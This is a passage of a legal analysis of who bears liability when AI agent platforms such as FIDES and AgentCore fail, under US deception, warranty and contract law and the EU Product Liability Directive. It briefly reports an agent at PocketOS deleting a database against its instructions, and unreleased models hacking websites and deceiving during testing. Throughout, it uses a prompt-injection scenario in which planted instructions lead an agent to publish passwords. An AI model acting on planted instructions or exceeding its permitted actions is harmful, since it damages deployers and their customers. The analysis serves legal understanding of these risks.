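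Misrepresentation is a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker intended others to act on the statement and either knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. It is negligent if a business carelessly gave false information to guide others in their own business. In both cases, the person suing must have justifiably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

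| Claim | Required state of mind | Must someone have relied on the statement? | Who can bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under Section 5 | None | No, if it was likely to mislead | The FTC |
| Express warranty | None | It must be part of the bargain | Usually the buyer |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Knowledge or recklessness | Yes | Someone the speaker meant to influence |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness | Yes | Someone the information was meant to guide |

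In its launch post for FIDES, Microsoft states that FIDES refuses to call `post_comment` while untrusted content is in scope, although the printed code lacks the setting for this. That sentence is specific enough for any of these claims because it is a statement of fact about how a product behaves. A deployer who copied the code, relied on the sentence and lost its passwords would have a better case than one who had relied on a general assurance of security. Microsoft could answer that the reliance is hard to justify because a programmer who read the code would have noticed the missing setting. It could also argue that there may have been no sale for a warranty to attach to, since it gives the toolkit away.

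### "Deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees"

AWS lists "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" among the key benefits of AgentCore Policy and says that enforcement at the Gateway stays reliable no matter how the agent is built.

A deterministic program gives the same result every time it receives the same input in the same circumstances. That result can still be wrong, because a program can apply a bad rule consistently. If a bug let the same forbidden request through every time, the claim of "enforcement" would be false, but the program would still be deterministic.

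Suppose the software project runs its bug-report agent on AgentCore instead of FIDES, with rules for reading files and posting comments.

| Failure | What happens on AgentCore | Effect on AWS's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement fault | The Gateway lets through a comment that a rule forbids | False |
| Misconfiguration | The deployer's rule permits comments after the agent has read private files | True but incomplete |
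| Declassification | A rule permits comments that the maintainer has approved, and the maintainer approves the passwords | True but incomplete |
| Permitted harmful action | The agent advises a user to delete a folder that contains the user's work | True but incomplete |

An incomplete statement can still be deceptive. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and accurate small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. On this page the main limit is easy to find, because the sentence directly below the heading refers to the Gateway and the readers are mostly engineers. If the agent could also reach GitHub by running a command with its own credentials, the Gateway would never check that request, but a careful engineer would have had notice of the gap. A deception case based on this heading alone would be weak. It would be stronger against a sales presentation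 that gave managers the same five words without mentioning the Gateway.

AWS goes further elsewhere on the page, writing that its checks on rules drafted from plain English find those that are too permissive, "ensuring customers catch these issues before enforcing policies". If the service drafted a rule that allowed far too much and the checks reported nothing, that statement would be false even though the Gateway had enforced the rule exactly. The misconfiguration would then be partly AWS's failure to keep its promise. How far the promise extends is debatable, since an automatic check can find a rule that permits everything but cannot detect that a particular file holds passwords unless someone has supplied that information.

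AWS also writes that CloudWatch, its monitoring service, logs every enforcement decision. A missing record would make that claim false in any of the four cases, and would most hurt a deployer that had done everything right and needed to prove it. By contrast, a single successful attack would not disprove AWS's description of the product as "reducing the risk of policy bypass through agent manipulation".

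### How regulators treated earlier security claims

The FTC's case against the video-meeting company Zoom depended on the meaning of "end-to-end encryption." According to the FTC's November 2020 complaint, Zoom told users from at least 2016 that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption. The term ordinarily means that only the participants can decrypt what they send, but Zoom kept keys that could have let it read the content of its customers' meetings. In an April 2020 blog post, the company conceded that its use of the term differed from the commonly accepted definition.

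The FTC did not need to show that anyone at Zoom had listened to a meeting, because Zoom's claim about its security was false when Zoom made it. Zoom settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine, but it had to set up a security programme, submit to regular outside assessments and stop misrepresenting its security. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement too lenient, partly because it gave customers nothing. Users who sued Zoom over its privacy and security practices later settled for $85 million.

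A company that sold "information-flow control" without tracking where data came from would be in a similar position. "Deterministic" and "policy" are harder to build a case on, because engineers use both words for several kinds of check, which gives a company more room to say afterwards that it meant a different one. For example, AgentCore's ordinary rules and FIDES's labels are both deterministic policies, but only FIDES tracks the data.

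Statements on a company's website can also mislead investors. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. Hackers had used the company's software updates to break into government agencies and businesses. The SEC's case relied heavily on a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong passwords and limits on employees' access. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds often ignored its own password rules and gave many employees administrator rights they did not need.

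In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claims over blog posts and press releases, which he considered too general to mislead an investor. He allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to continue because it made specific statements about access controls and passwords, and the SEC had pointed to internal evidence that those statements were untrue. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. The 2024 ruling is still a useful guide to legal risk. By its reasoning, a documented description of what a policy engine blocks would carry more risk than a slogan about trust.

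Investors who sue must also show the executives' state of mind. Investors sued CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed computers around the world in July 2024, over statements made before the crash. A judge dismissed the suit in January 2026 because the investors had not adequately alleged that the executives had a motive to mislead or were severely reckless, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). The investors did not appeal, and the judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts. Investors could make the allegation missing from that case if a platform developer's engineers had known for months that the policy engine skipped certain folders, but not if nobody had discovered the bug.

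### DoNotPay and Rytr

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced cases against two AI companies over different conduct. DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's work. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC objected to Rytr's writing tool because users could easily fake customer reviews with it, generating detailed ones from very little input.

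Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented from the Rytr case but supported the one against DoNotPay. According to Brinsa's commentary on his position, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Ferguson thinks a company that sells a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. Under his chairmanship, the FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. According to Zweifel-Keegan's opinion column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, the FTC concluded that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5 and had burdened AI innovation.

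For a declared policy, then, the wording of the advertisement matters more than what the agent can do. Microsoft would be in Rytr's position if someone used Agent Framework to build a spam tool, but in DoNotPay's if it claimed that FIDES blocked something it did not block. The same distinction applies to the four failures. An enforcement fault contradicts the developer's claim, whereas a harmful action that the policy permits usually shows only that the agent could do harm, unless the developer also advertised the agent's judgement.

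### Ferguson's remarks on "rogue" agents

Speaking about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", as Brinsa quotes him. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed that a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. He did not think this was the time for new laws and preferred to apply existing ones. He suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

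No statute, FTC rule or court decision adopts these remarks, and a company could contest them in any case the FTC brought. Zweifel-Keegan believes that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need permanent logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. This is a columnist's inference about what would help a company defend itself, and it is sensible advice. A company does not violate Section 5 merely by keeping poor logs, but if it has advertised complete logs, as AWS does, poor ones make that claim false.

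Ferguson's comparison also fits some failures better than others. The maintainer told the bug-report agent to answer issues, but the attacker told it to publish the passwords, and it did. Because the agent was following a stranger's instructions, the comparison does not settle who should pay. At PocketOS, nobody told the agent to delete the database, and doing so went against its written instructions. Brinsa argues that the agent never exceeded the access people had given it. This suggests that liability lies with whoever issued or designed the access token, but the deployer and the hosting company disagree about which of them that was.

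Other experts, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, say US law may not cover rogue agents, even though the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agreed in Senate testimony that agents are not independent of their creators but considered the hacking laws poorly suited to them. The main federal hacking statute requires a person to gain access intentionally, and a company whose agent breaks into a system by mistake may not have intended to do so. Deception law avoids this difficulty because the FTC does not need to prove intent.

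The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety, in an inquiry it opened earlier in 2026. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed it the same day, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

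On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas the agency uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. According to the one unnamed source in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. CBS News also covered the demands in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

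The incidents behind the inquiry mostly involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively during testing, not customers' data-flow policies. Of the FTC's demands, the request for marketing materials matters most to platform developers because it would let the agency compare the companies' public statements with their internal records. The FTC was still gathering evidence in mid-October. Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general had already sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, on the day the FTC sent its demands, for allegedly misleading users about how safe its chatbot was.

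### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies use the phrase "shared responsibility" to tell customers which security tasks are theirs. According to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS is responsible for "security of the cloud", which means protecting the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer is responsible for "security in the cloud". The customer's responsibility depends on which service it uses, and includes taking account of how sensitive the data is and which laws apply. Microsoft divides responsibility similarly in its documentation for Agent Framework.

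For the bug-report agent, both companies would make the deployer responsible for choosing labels, rules and approval settings. AWS's responsibility for the platform's enforcement code is less clear than a deployer might assume. AWS undertakes to protect infrastructure and to provide services that customers can use securely. The Gateway's logic could be faulty even if the infrastructure were protected, and the deployer would then have to rely on the second, vaguer undertaking.

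The division of responsibilities also fails when the platform developer chooses the bad setting, as Salesforce did in the ForcedLeak case. The developer is responsible for such a misconfiguration even under its own account of who does what.

In any case, the AgentCore page allocates tasks, not losses, and sets no limit on what AWS must pay if it fails at its part. A court might still use such a page as evidence. A deployer who claims to have believed that the platform would label its files correctly will have difficulty if the documentation gave that job to the deployer. (Audit reports contain similar lists of customer duties, which matter when a deployer relies on a security certificate.)

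### "As is" and "experimental"

The financial terms are in the licence or customer agreement. Microsoft publishes Agent Framework under the MIT License, a common open-source licence that provides the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and excludes liability for any damages that arise from using it. AWS charges for AgentCore, but in 2025 its standard customer agreement also provided services "as is" and disclaimed warranties except where the law forbade this or the agreement provided otherwise.

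An "as is" term reliably removes implied warranties, which the law would otherwise add to a sale, such as the warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. It is less effective against an express warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a court tries to read the specific promise and the general disclaimer as consistent, and if it cannot, it enforces the promise over the disclaimer. A seller who describes a product as blocking private data therefore cannot cancel that description with a general disclaimer in the same contract.

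Most business contracts contain a merger clause stating that the signed agreement is the whole agreement. Courts then usually refuse to treat earlier advertisements and blog posts as part of the contract. The deployer can then rely only on promises that the contract contains or refers to, so promises made only in the product's documentation count only if the contract mentions that documentation.

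In its quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said it typically warrants that its cloud services will perform in line with general industry standards and materially in accordance with its online help documentation. If a platform developer gave the same warranty for a policy engine, an enforcement fault would normally be a breach of contract, since the documentation describes what the engine refuses. A misconfiguration by the deployer would not be a breach by the developer, because the engine would have behaved as documented. The word "materially" allows the vendor small deviations from the documentation, but it would be unlikely to excuse a leak of every password in a project.

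Neither disclaimer prevents the FTC from acting, because the FTC is not a party to the contract and does not need a warranty. A fraud claim can often survive both disclaimers too.

Microsoft labels FIDES "experimental", which warns developers that the software may change or contain faults. This makes it harder for a deployer who relied on it for live customer data to argue that the reliance was reasonable. But Microsoft also invites developers, in the title of its launch post, to stop prompt injection from hijacking their agents, and a general warning that software is unfinished does not correct a specific false statement about it. If Microsoft knew of a specific gap, describing it would be much safer than relying on the label.

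### Liability caps and indemnities

A liability cap sets the most that one party can recover from the other. The AWS agreement of 2025 limited AWS's total liability to what the customer had paid, over the previous 12 months, for the service that gave rise to the claim. The rest of the customer's AWS bill did not count. Suppose the project pays $500 a month for AgentCore and the leak costs it $400,000 in investigations, notices to customers and lost business. The cap is

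12 × $500 = $6,000

which is 1.5% of the loss. Even that amount may be out of reach, because the agreement also excluded indirect losses and lost profits. These exclusions apply before the cap does, and they cover many of the costs that a data leak causes. A cap based on fees also bears no relation to the value of the data, so a cheap service that guards valuable records leaves almost all the risk with the deployer.

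An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Vendors tend to offer narrow indemnities. CrowdStrike generally indemnifies customers against claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property, which would not help with a leak. It also offers users of its managed service, Falcon Complete, a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach and is backed by an insurance policy. Platform developers could sell a similar warranty for enforcement faults that originate in their own code and that the deployer cannot prevent.

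A contract can also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. Under the 2025 AWS agreement, customers had to defend and compensate AWS for losses from third-party claims concerning their use of its services. If a person whose records leaked sued AWS, AWS could try to pass the cost to the software project that deployed the agent. The project might then have to pay for AWS's losses as well as its own losses above the cap. If AWS's own enforcement code had caused the leak, the project might still avoid paying AWS, depending on the contract's wording and state law. Many courts require clear language before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

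### When a cap fails: *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

The dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike is testing whether a liability cap holds when a security vendor's own software causes the damage. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon security software for Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its direct losses at more than $500 million, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

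Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. The complaint begins with how CrowdStrike had advertised itself, and its nine counts include breach of contract, fraud, gross negligence, computer trespass, product defect and deceptive business practices. The contract's liability cap applies if the dispute is only about the contract, so Delta needed claims that might fall outside the cap.

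CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case as an attempt to get around the agreement, which limited its liability and excluded indirect and consequential losses. It also relied on Georgia's economic loss rule, NBC Philadelphia reported. That rule generally prevents a company from using tort law to recover purely financial losses from a broken contract.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue. Georgia courts do not normally allow a contract to excuse gross negligence, which means failing to take even the slight care that a careless person would take. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". She wrote that these allegations were sufficient under the "indulgent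 standards" that apply to a motion to dismiss, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so Delta still has to prove them.

The court also let the computer trespass claim proceed. Delta says CrowdStrike had no permission to install the update because Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. An agent platform could face the same argument if it changed policy settings on a deployer's system after the deployer had refused such changes.

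Delta's claims about CrowdStrike's statements were less successful. The judge rejected its claim that false statements made before the companies' agreement of 30 June 2022 had fraudulently induced it to sign. Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and under Georgia's consumer protection statute. An advertisement may therefore help a customer less in court than proof that nobody tested the software.

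The ruling did not remove the cap. CRN reports that Delta's "general arguments" for recovering more than the contract allows did not persuade the judge. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the cap to limit any remaining claims to single-digit millions of dollars, though no court has adopted his figure. If he is right, Delta could recover at most 2% of the loss it claims. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help, an argument that could reduce the award even if the cap does not apply.

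The parties were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter to 30 April 2026, almost two years after the crash. Despite the cap, CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses connected with the incident and related matters, after insurance, by the end of that quarter.

The case suggests that a deployer using an agent platform has the best chance of escaping a liability cap after an enforcement fault, and then only if the developer skipped elementary precautions. If the developer released an untested Gateway update that disabled every "forbid" rule, that would resemble Delta's account of the Falcon update. A rare error in one type of folder that reasonable testing missed would probably be ordinary negligence, and the cap would usually apply. If the deployer itself raised the confidentiality limit on `post_comment`, or its maintainer approved the passwords,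 the developer may not have been careless at all.

### Why the contract does not bind an injured outsider

A contract binds only those who agree to it. A customer whose records are opened with the stolen password has signed nothing with Microsoft or AWS, so neither company can use its cap or its "as is" clause to limit what it owes that customer. If a court ordered AWS to pay that customer $2 million, the $6,000 cap in the project's agreement would not reduce the award. AWS could only try to recover the money from the project through the indemnity.

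The same principle prevents the customer from enforcing the promises in that contract. An outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties intended it to benefit that outsider, and business agreements commonly include a clause denying any such intent. State laws extend some warranties to people the buyer's product injures, but often only for physical injury. A misrepresentation claim would not help much either, because a customer who had never heard of FIDES cannot have relied on what Microsoft said about it. Any contract between the customer and the software project may contain its own liability cap.

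People who are not bound by the cap may still lose. Airline passengers who lost flights in the CrowdStrike crash had no contract with CrowdStrike, and they sued it for negligence and public nuisance. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed their case because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The Act applied even though the passengers had sued CrowdStrike instead of the airlines, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed the dismissal in May without giving reasons. The Act would not block claims over customer records leaked from a software project, but those customers would still have to show that Microsoft, AWS or the project owed them a legal duty without a contract. The main possible sources of that duty are product liability and negligence law.

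## Product liability in the European Union

In the European Union, a person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without having a contract with it. This liability is strict, meaning the manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable care. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly includes software. But it compensates only for injuries, damaged property and destroyed private data, so most victims of a leak will get nothing under it.

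Contract terms such as an "as is" clause or a liability cap do not limit this liability towards the injured person, and national law may not set a financial ceiling on it either. But only human beings can claim, so a company that loses money because its agent platform failed has to rely on its contract or on national fault law.

### When and where the rules apply

The EU's 27 member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Their laws may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows this.

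The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old rules still applied only to products marketed before that day, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

AWS released AgentCore Policy in March 2026 and Microsoft launched FIDES in May, so the versions released that spring remain under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software was a product. An update that substantially modifies a product brings it under the new rules from the day of the update. The directive does not specify how to treat an ordinary new release, or a new subscription to a cloud service that was already on the market. Early disputes about agent platforms may therefore depend on when the product was placed on the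 market or substantially modified.

Many countries will be late in transposing the directive. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 states by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished, bringing the total to at least four. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

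In the other states, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, so a claim may still fail if an old statute clearly excludes it.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The directive treats software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. AgentCore is therefore a product, although American warranty law might not cover it because it is a cloud service. Information is not a product. The directive's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) give the content of e-books and "mere source code" as examples of information.

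A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their own name on it. The definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a deployer can be a manufacturer. A company that builds a bug-report agent with Agent Framework and uses it in its business is the manufacturer of that agent, even if it never sells a copy. Microsoft is the manufacturer of the framework and the model provider is the manufacturer of the model, both of which are components of the agent.

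Merely using AI does not make someone a manufacturer. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds his own software, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. The directive also applies to products that a business puts into service without selling them, so Januschewsky may be wrong to assume that the tools he has built for himself are outside the rules because he does not market them.

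If a defective component makes the agent defective, the injured person can sue the manufacturers of both. Each is liable for the full amount, and whoever pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. Contract terms can affect that recovery, because the ban on liability caps protects only the injured person. For example, if the deployer has built its agent on AgentCore and pays a customer €50,000 for damage caused by a fault in the Gateway, AWS could point to the cap in their agreement when the deployer tries to recover the money. The directive also lets very small software companies agree in advance with the manufacturer using their component that it will not seek recovery from them, so the deployer may be unable to recover anything from a two-person firm that sold it a faulty `read_file` tool.

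If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

### When a deployer modifies someone else's product

A deployer can also become the manufacturer of a product it did not develop. This happens if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Some product safety rules define what is substantial. Where they do not, the directive sets two conditions, and a modification must meet both:

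- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Raising the cap on `post_comment` so that it accepts private data increases the risk. But Microsoft supplies the setting and presumably considered that people would use it, so the change probably fails the first condition. A company that removed the comparison of labels from FIDES's code and sold the result as its own secure platform would probably meet both conditions. A deployer that gives the bug-report agent a tool for deleting files on users' computers is harder to classify. The tool lets the agent do a new kind of damage, but Agent Framework exists so that people can add tools to it. The answer could depend on Microsoft's risk assessment, which the deployer may never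 have seen.

A substantial modification does not release the original manufacturer from liability for existing defects. The modifier is not liable if it proves that the damage came from a part the modification did not affect.

The deployer of the bug-report agent can usually be liable without having modified anything, because it assembled the agent and is therefore its manufacturer. The rule on modification matters more for deployers who alter a vendor's finished agent.

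### Frameworks that a company gives away

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An activity can be commercial even if no price is charged, and the directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge. Publishing code in an open repository counts as putting it on the market only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity.

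Microsoft offers Agent Framework for free under an open-source licence. If it does so to attract customers to its paid cloud services, the framework has a business purpose and the open-source exemption probably does not cover it. This is arguable because the recitals give only two clear signs that open-source software is commercial: the supplier charges a price, or it takes personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Januschewsky thinks a free tool on a company's website counts as commercial because of the business setting, but he writes that he is not quite sure.

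Microsoft could also argue that a Python package is "mere source code". The argument is weak because Python programs normally run from their source code, and accepting it would exclude a large share of the world's software from the directive.

Volunteers who run an agent for a non-commercial project are not liable as manufacturers, because they do not supply or use it in the course of business. If a company later builds their code into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteers, is responsible for defects in that code.

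### The test of defectiveness

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. A court asks what the public at large may expect, taking account of the people the product is for, rather than what the injured person knew or believed. A customer who has never heard of FIDES can therefore use this test, even though they could not sue for misrepresentation.

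The court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 bear directly on an agent platform.

A product's presentation, including its instructions, helps determine whether it is defective. Microsoft's statement about when FIDES blocks `post_comment` would be evidence of how much safety people could expect. The label "experimental" would also be evidence, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

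Courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, when deciding whether a product is defective. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A maintainer who approves the thirtieth request of the day without reading it behaves in much the same way.

A court must also consider mandatory safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act are likely sources of these. A security vulnerability can make a product defective. Unplanned behaviour can too, because under the recitals a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

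If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts toward finding it defective. The directive's recitals give smoke alarms as an example. A policy engine seems to belong in this category, although its manufacturer could object that the engine mainly prevents leaks, which the directive does not count as "damage". The objection is weaker for rules that stop an agent from overwriting or deleting files.

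### Which of the four failures reveal a defect

| Failure | What the claimant would call defective | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement fault | FIDES, because it did not apply correct settings | Showing that the settings were correct |
| Misconfiguration | FIDES's default, or the agent that the deployer built | A programmer left out the label |
| Declassification | The approval request, if it hides what will be published | A person made the decision |
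| Permitted harmful action | The agent as a whole, or its model | The policy worked as described |

An enforcement fault is the easiest of these to establish as a defect, because FIDES has failed at the task it exists for. A person claiming under the directive would not have to prove carelessness, so it does not matter how well Microsoft tested the code. Delta, by contrast, is trying to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

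If a misconfiguration caused the harm, the claimant could argue that FIDES is unsafe because it treats the output of unlabelled tools as public by default. Someone will eventually forget to label a tool, and Microsoft evidently foresaw this, because its documentation explains what happens then. Microsoft would reply that its customers are programmers who can read the documentation and that a private default would block many harmless comments. It could add that under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The claimant seems to have the stronger case, because forgetting a label is easy and leads to a leak under this default.

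The case against Microsoft is much weaker if the deployer itself raised the cap on `post_comment`. The defect is then in the deployer's agent, and a component manufacturer is not liable for a defect that results from the design of the larger product. In the ForcedLeak case, by contrast, Salesforce left an expired domain on its own platform's approved list. Because no deployer made that choice, the defect would be about as easy to prove as an enforcement fault.

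If the maintainer approves the release of the passwords, FIDES has done what its settings required, so the claim would have to be about the design of the approval request. The claimant has a good argument if the request did not show what the agent would publish, especially since manufacturers can foresee that people will approve some requests carelessly. If the request displayed the passwords in full, it would be difficult to call the product defective.

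Suppose the agent tells a user to delete a folder that contains the user's work, and the policy permits this. FIDES is probably not defective, because it was never presented as a way to prevent bad advice. The agent may be defective, and the deployer is its manufacturer. The model provider could also be liable if the model was a defective component.

Even then, the manufacturer could argue that the advice was information and that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021, under the old directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A court might treat an agent differently, since software produced the advice for one user's problem. The manufacturer's argument does not apply if the agent deletes the folder itself, because the software's action then causes the damage directly.

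### Getting and using evidence

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would often be impossible for someone outside the companies involved, so the directive gives claimants access to evidence. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to compile its records into a new document that a non-specialist can follow.

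A disclosure order cannot produce records that were never made, and FIDES may not log the calls it allows. The deployer usually holds the agent's settings and logs. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a customer who sues only Microsoft would need national procedural law to obtain those records from the deployer.

A court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

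- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this type of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding.

The second situation includes products that cannot keep a log that the law requires. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

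A further presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove. They then have to show only that the defect or its causal role is likely. They do not have to explain how an AI system works internally or prove that their case is difficult. The defendant can rebut this and all the other presumptions.

This presumption will probably help claimants more in claims about the model than in claims about the policy. FIDES compares labels using ordinary code, so an expert with the same version, labels and settings can repeat the check and see whether it should have blocked the comment. Nobody can examine a model's decision in the same way, so a claimant who says the agent chose badly has a better argument that proof is excessively difficult. The threshold may also differ between countries, because according to Reed Smith, the Finnish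 and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording. The directive does not expressly allow this, and the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### Defences and control after release

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or a connected digital service within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still supply updates generally keeps control of its product.

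AWS runs AgentCore on its own computers and decides when to change it, so it could rarely use the defence. If an update stopped the Gateway from applying "forbid" rules, AWS would be liable for the resulting damage even though the service was sound when it launched. Microsoft has less control over deployers' downloaded copies of Agent Framework. It can publish a correction but cannot make deployers install it, and the recitals state that a manufacturer should not be liable if the owner of a product fails to install an update.

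Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. The defence does not cover defects that could be discovered but not fixed. Researchers have known about prompt injection for years, so a model provider could not use this defence for a model that follows planted instructions. The provider would have to argue that the model was not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a model to resist every attack. Countries may restrict the defence, and Finland plans to continue excluding it.

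Manufacturers are also not liable for products they did not put on the market. Microsoft could use this defence if the November 2026 attack, in which someone uploaded two poisoned versions of Agent Framework, happened again under the new rules. A claimant might respond that the poisoned package was a new version of a product Microsoft had long supplied, and that poor protection of its publishing process was a defect. The outcome is uncertain because the directive covers the safety of products, not how carefully a company guards its upload accounts.

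### The attacker's part and the victim's own fault

Most failures of the bug-report agent start with a stranger who plants an instruction. The manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same if a third party's act contributed to the damage. The recitals' example is a third party who exploits a security vulnerability. A manufacturer whose defective product let the attack succeed must therefore pay in full, even if the police never find the attacker.

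The maintainer who approves a harmful comment is normally a third party too. If the product is defective, that approval does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to an injured customer. However, the approval can be a reason to find that the product was not defective.

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A maintainer who lost private photographs after approving a deletion request without reading it could face this argument, as could anyone who ignored a security update that would have prevented the damage. A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* describes the same rule in the German bill.

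### What damage counts

The directive covers three types of damage. The first is death and personal injury, including psychological harm that a doctor recognises as a medical condition. The second is damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. The third is the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Pure economic loss (a financial loss without any injury or damaged property) and infringements of privacy do not by themselves lead to liability under the directive. The directive also distinguishes the destruction of data from a leak.

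| What happens | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The agent publishes the project's passwords or a company's trade secret | No |
| The agent publishes a customer's records | No, although data protection law may provide compensation |
| A project loses sales because users no longer trust it | No |
| The agent deletes the only copy of a person's family photographs | Yes |
| The agent deletes a freelancer's files for a client | No |
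| The agent deletes photographs that the owner can restore free of charge from a backup | Usually not, because there is no financial loss |

The claims in the "Yes" row can include the cost of recovering the data. *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, uses a similar example of an app that wipes a photo library. Under the old rules, claimants had to bear the first €500 of property damage, but the new rules remove that deduction.

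The rules differ for data and physical property used for both work and private life. If a defective agent ruined a laptop used for both, the owner could claim for the laptop but not for a document used for both, because data with any professional use is not covered. That would exclude many people's files, and certainly a maintainer's work for a commercial software project.

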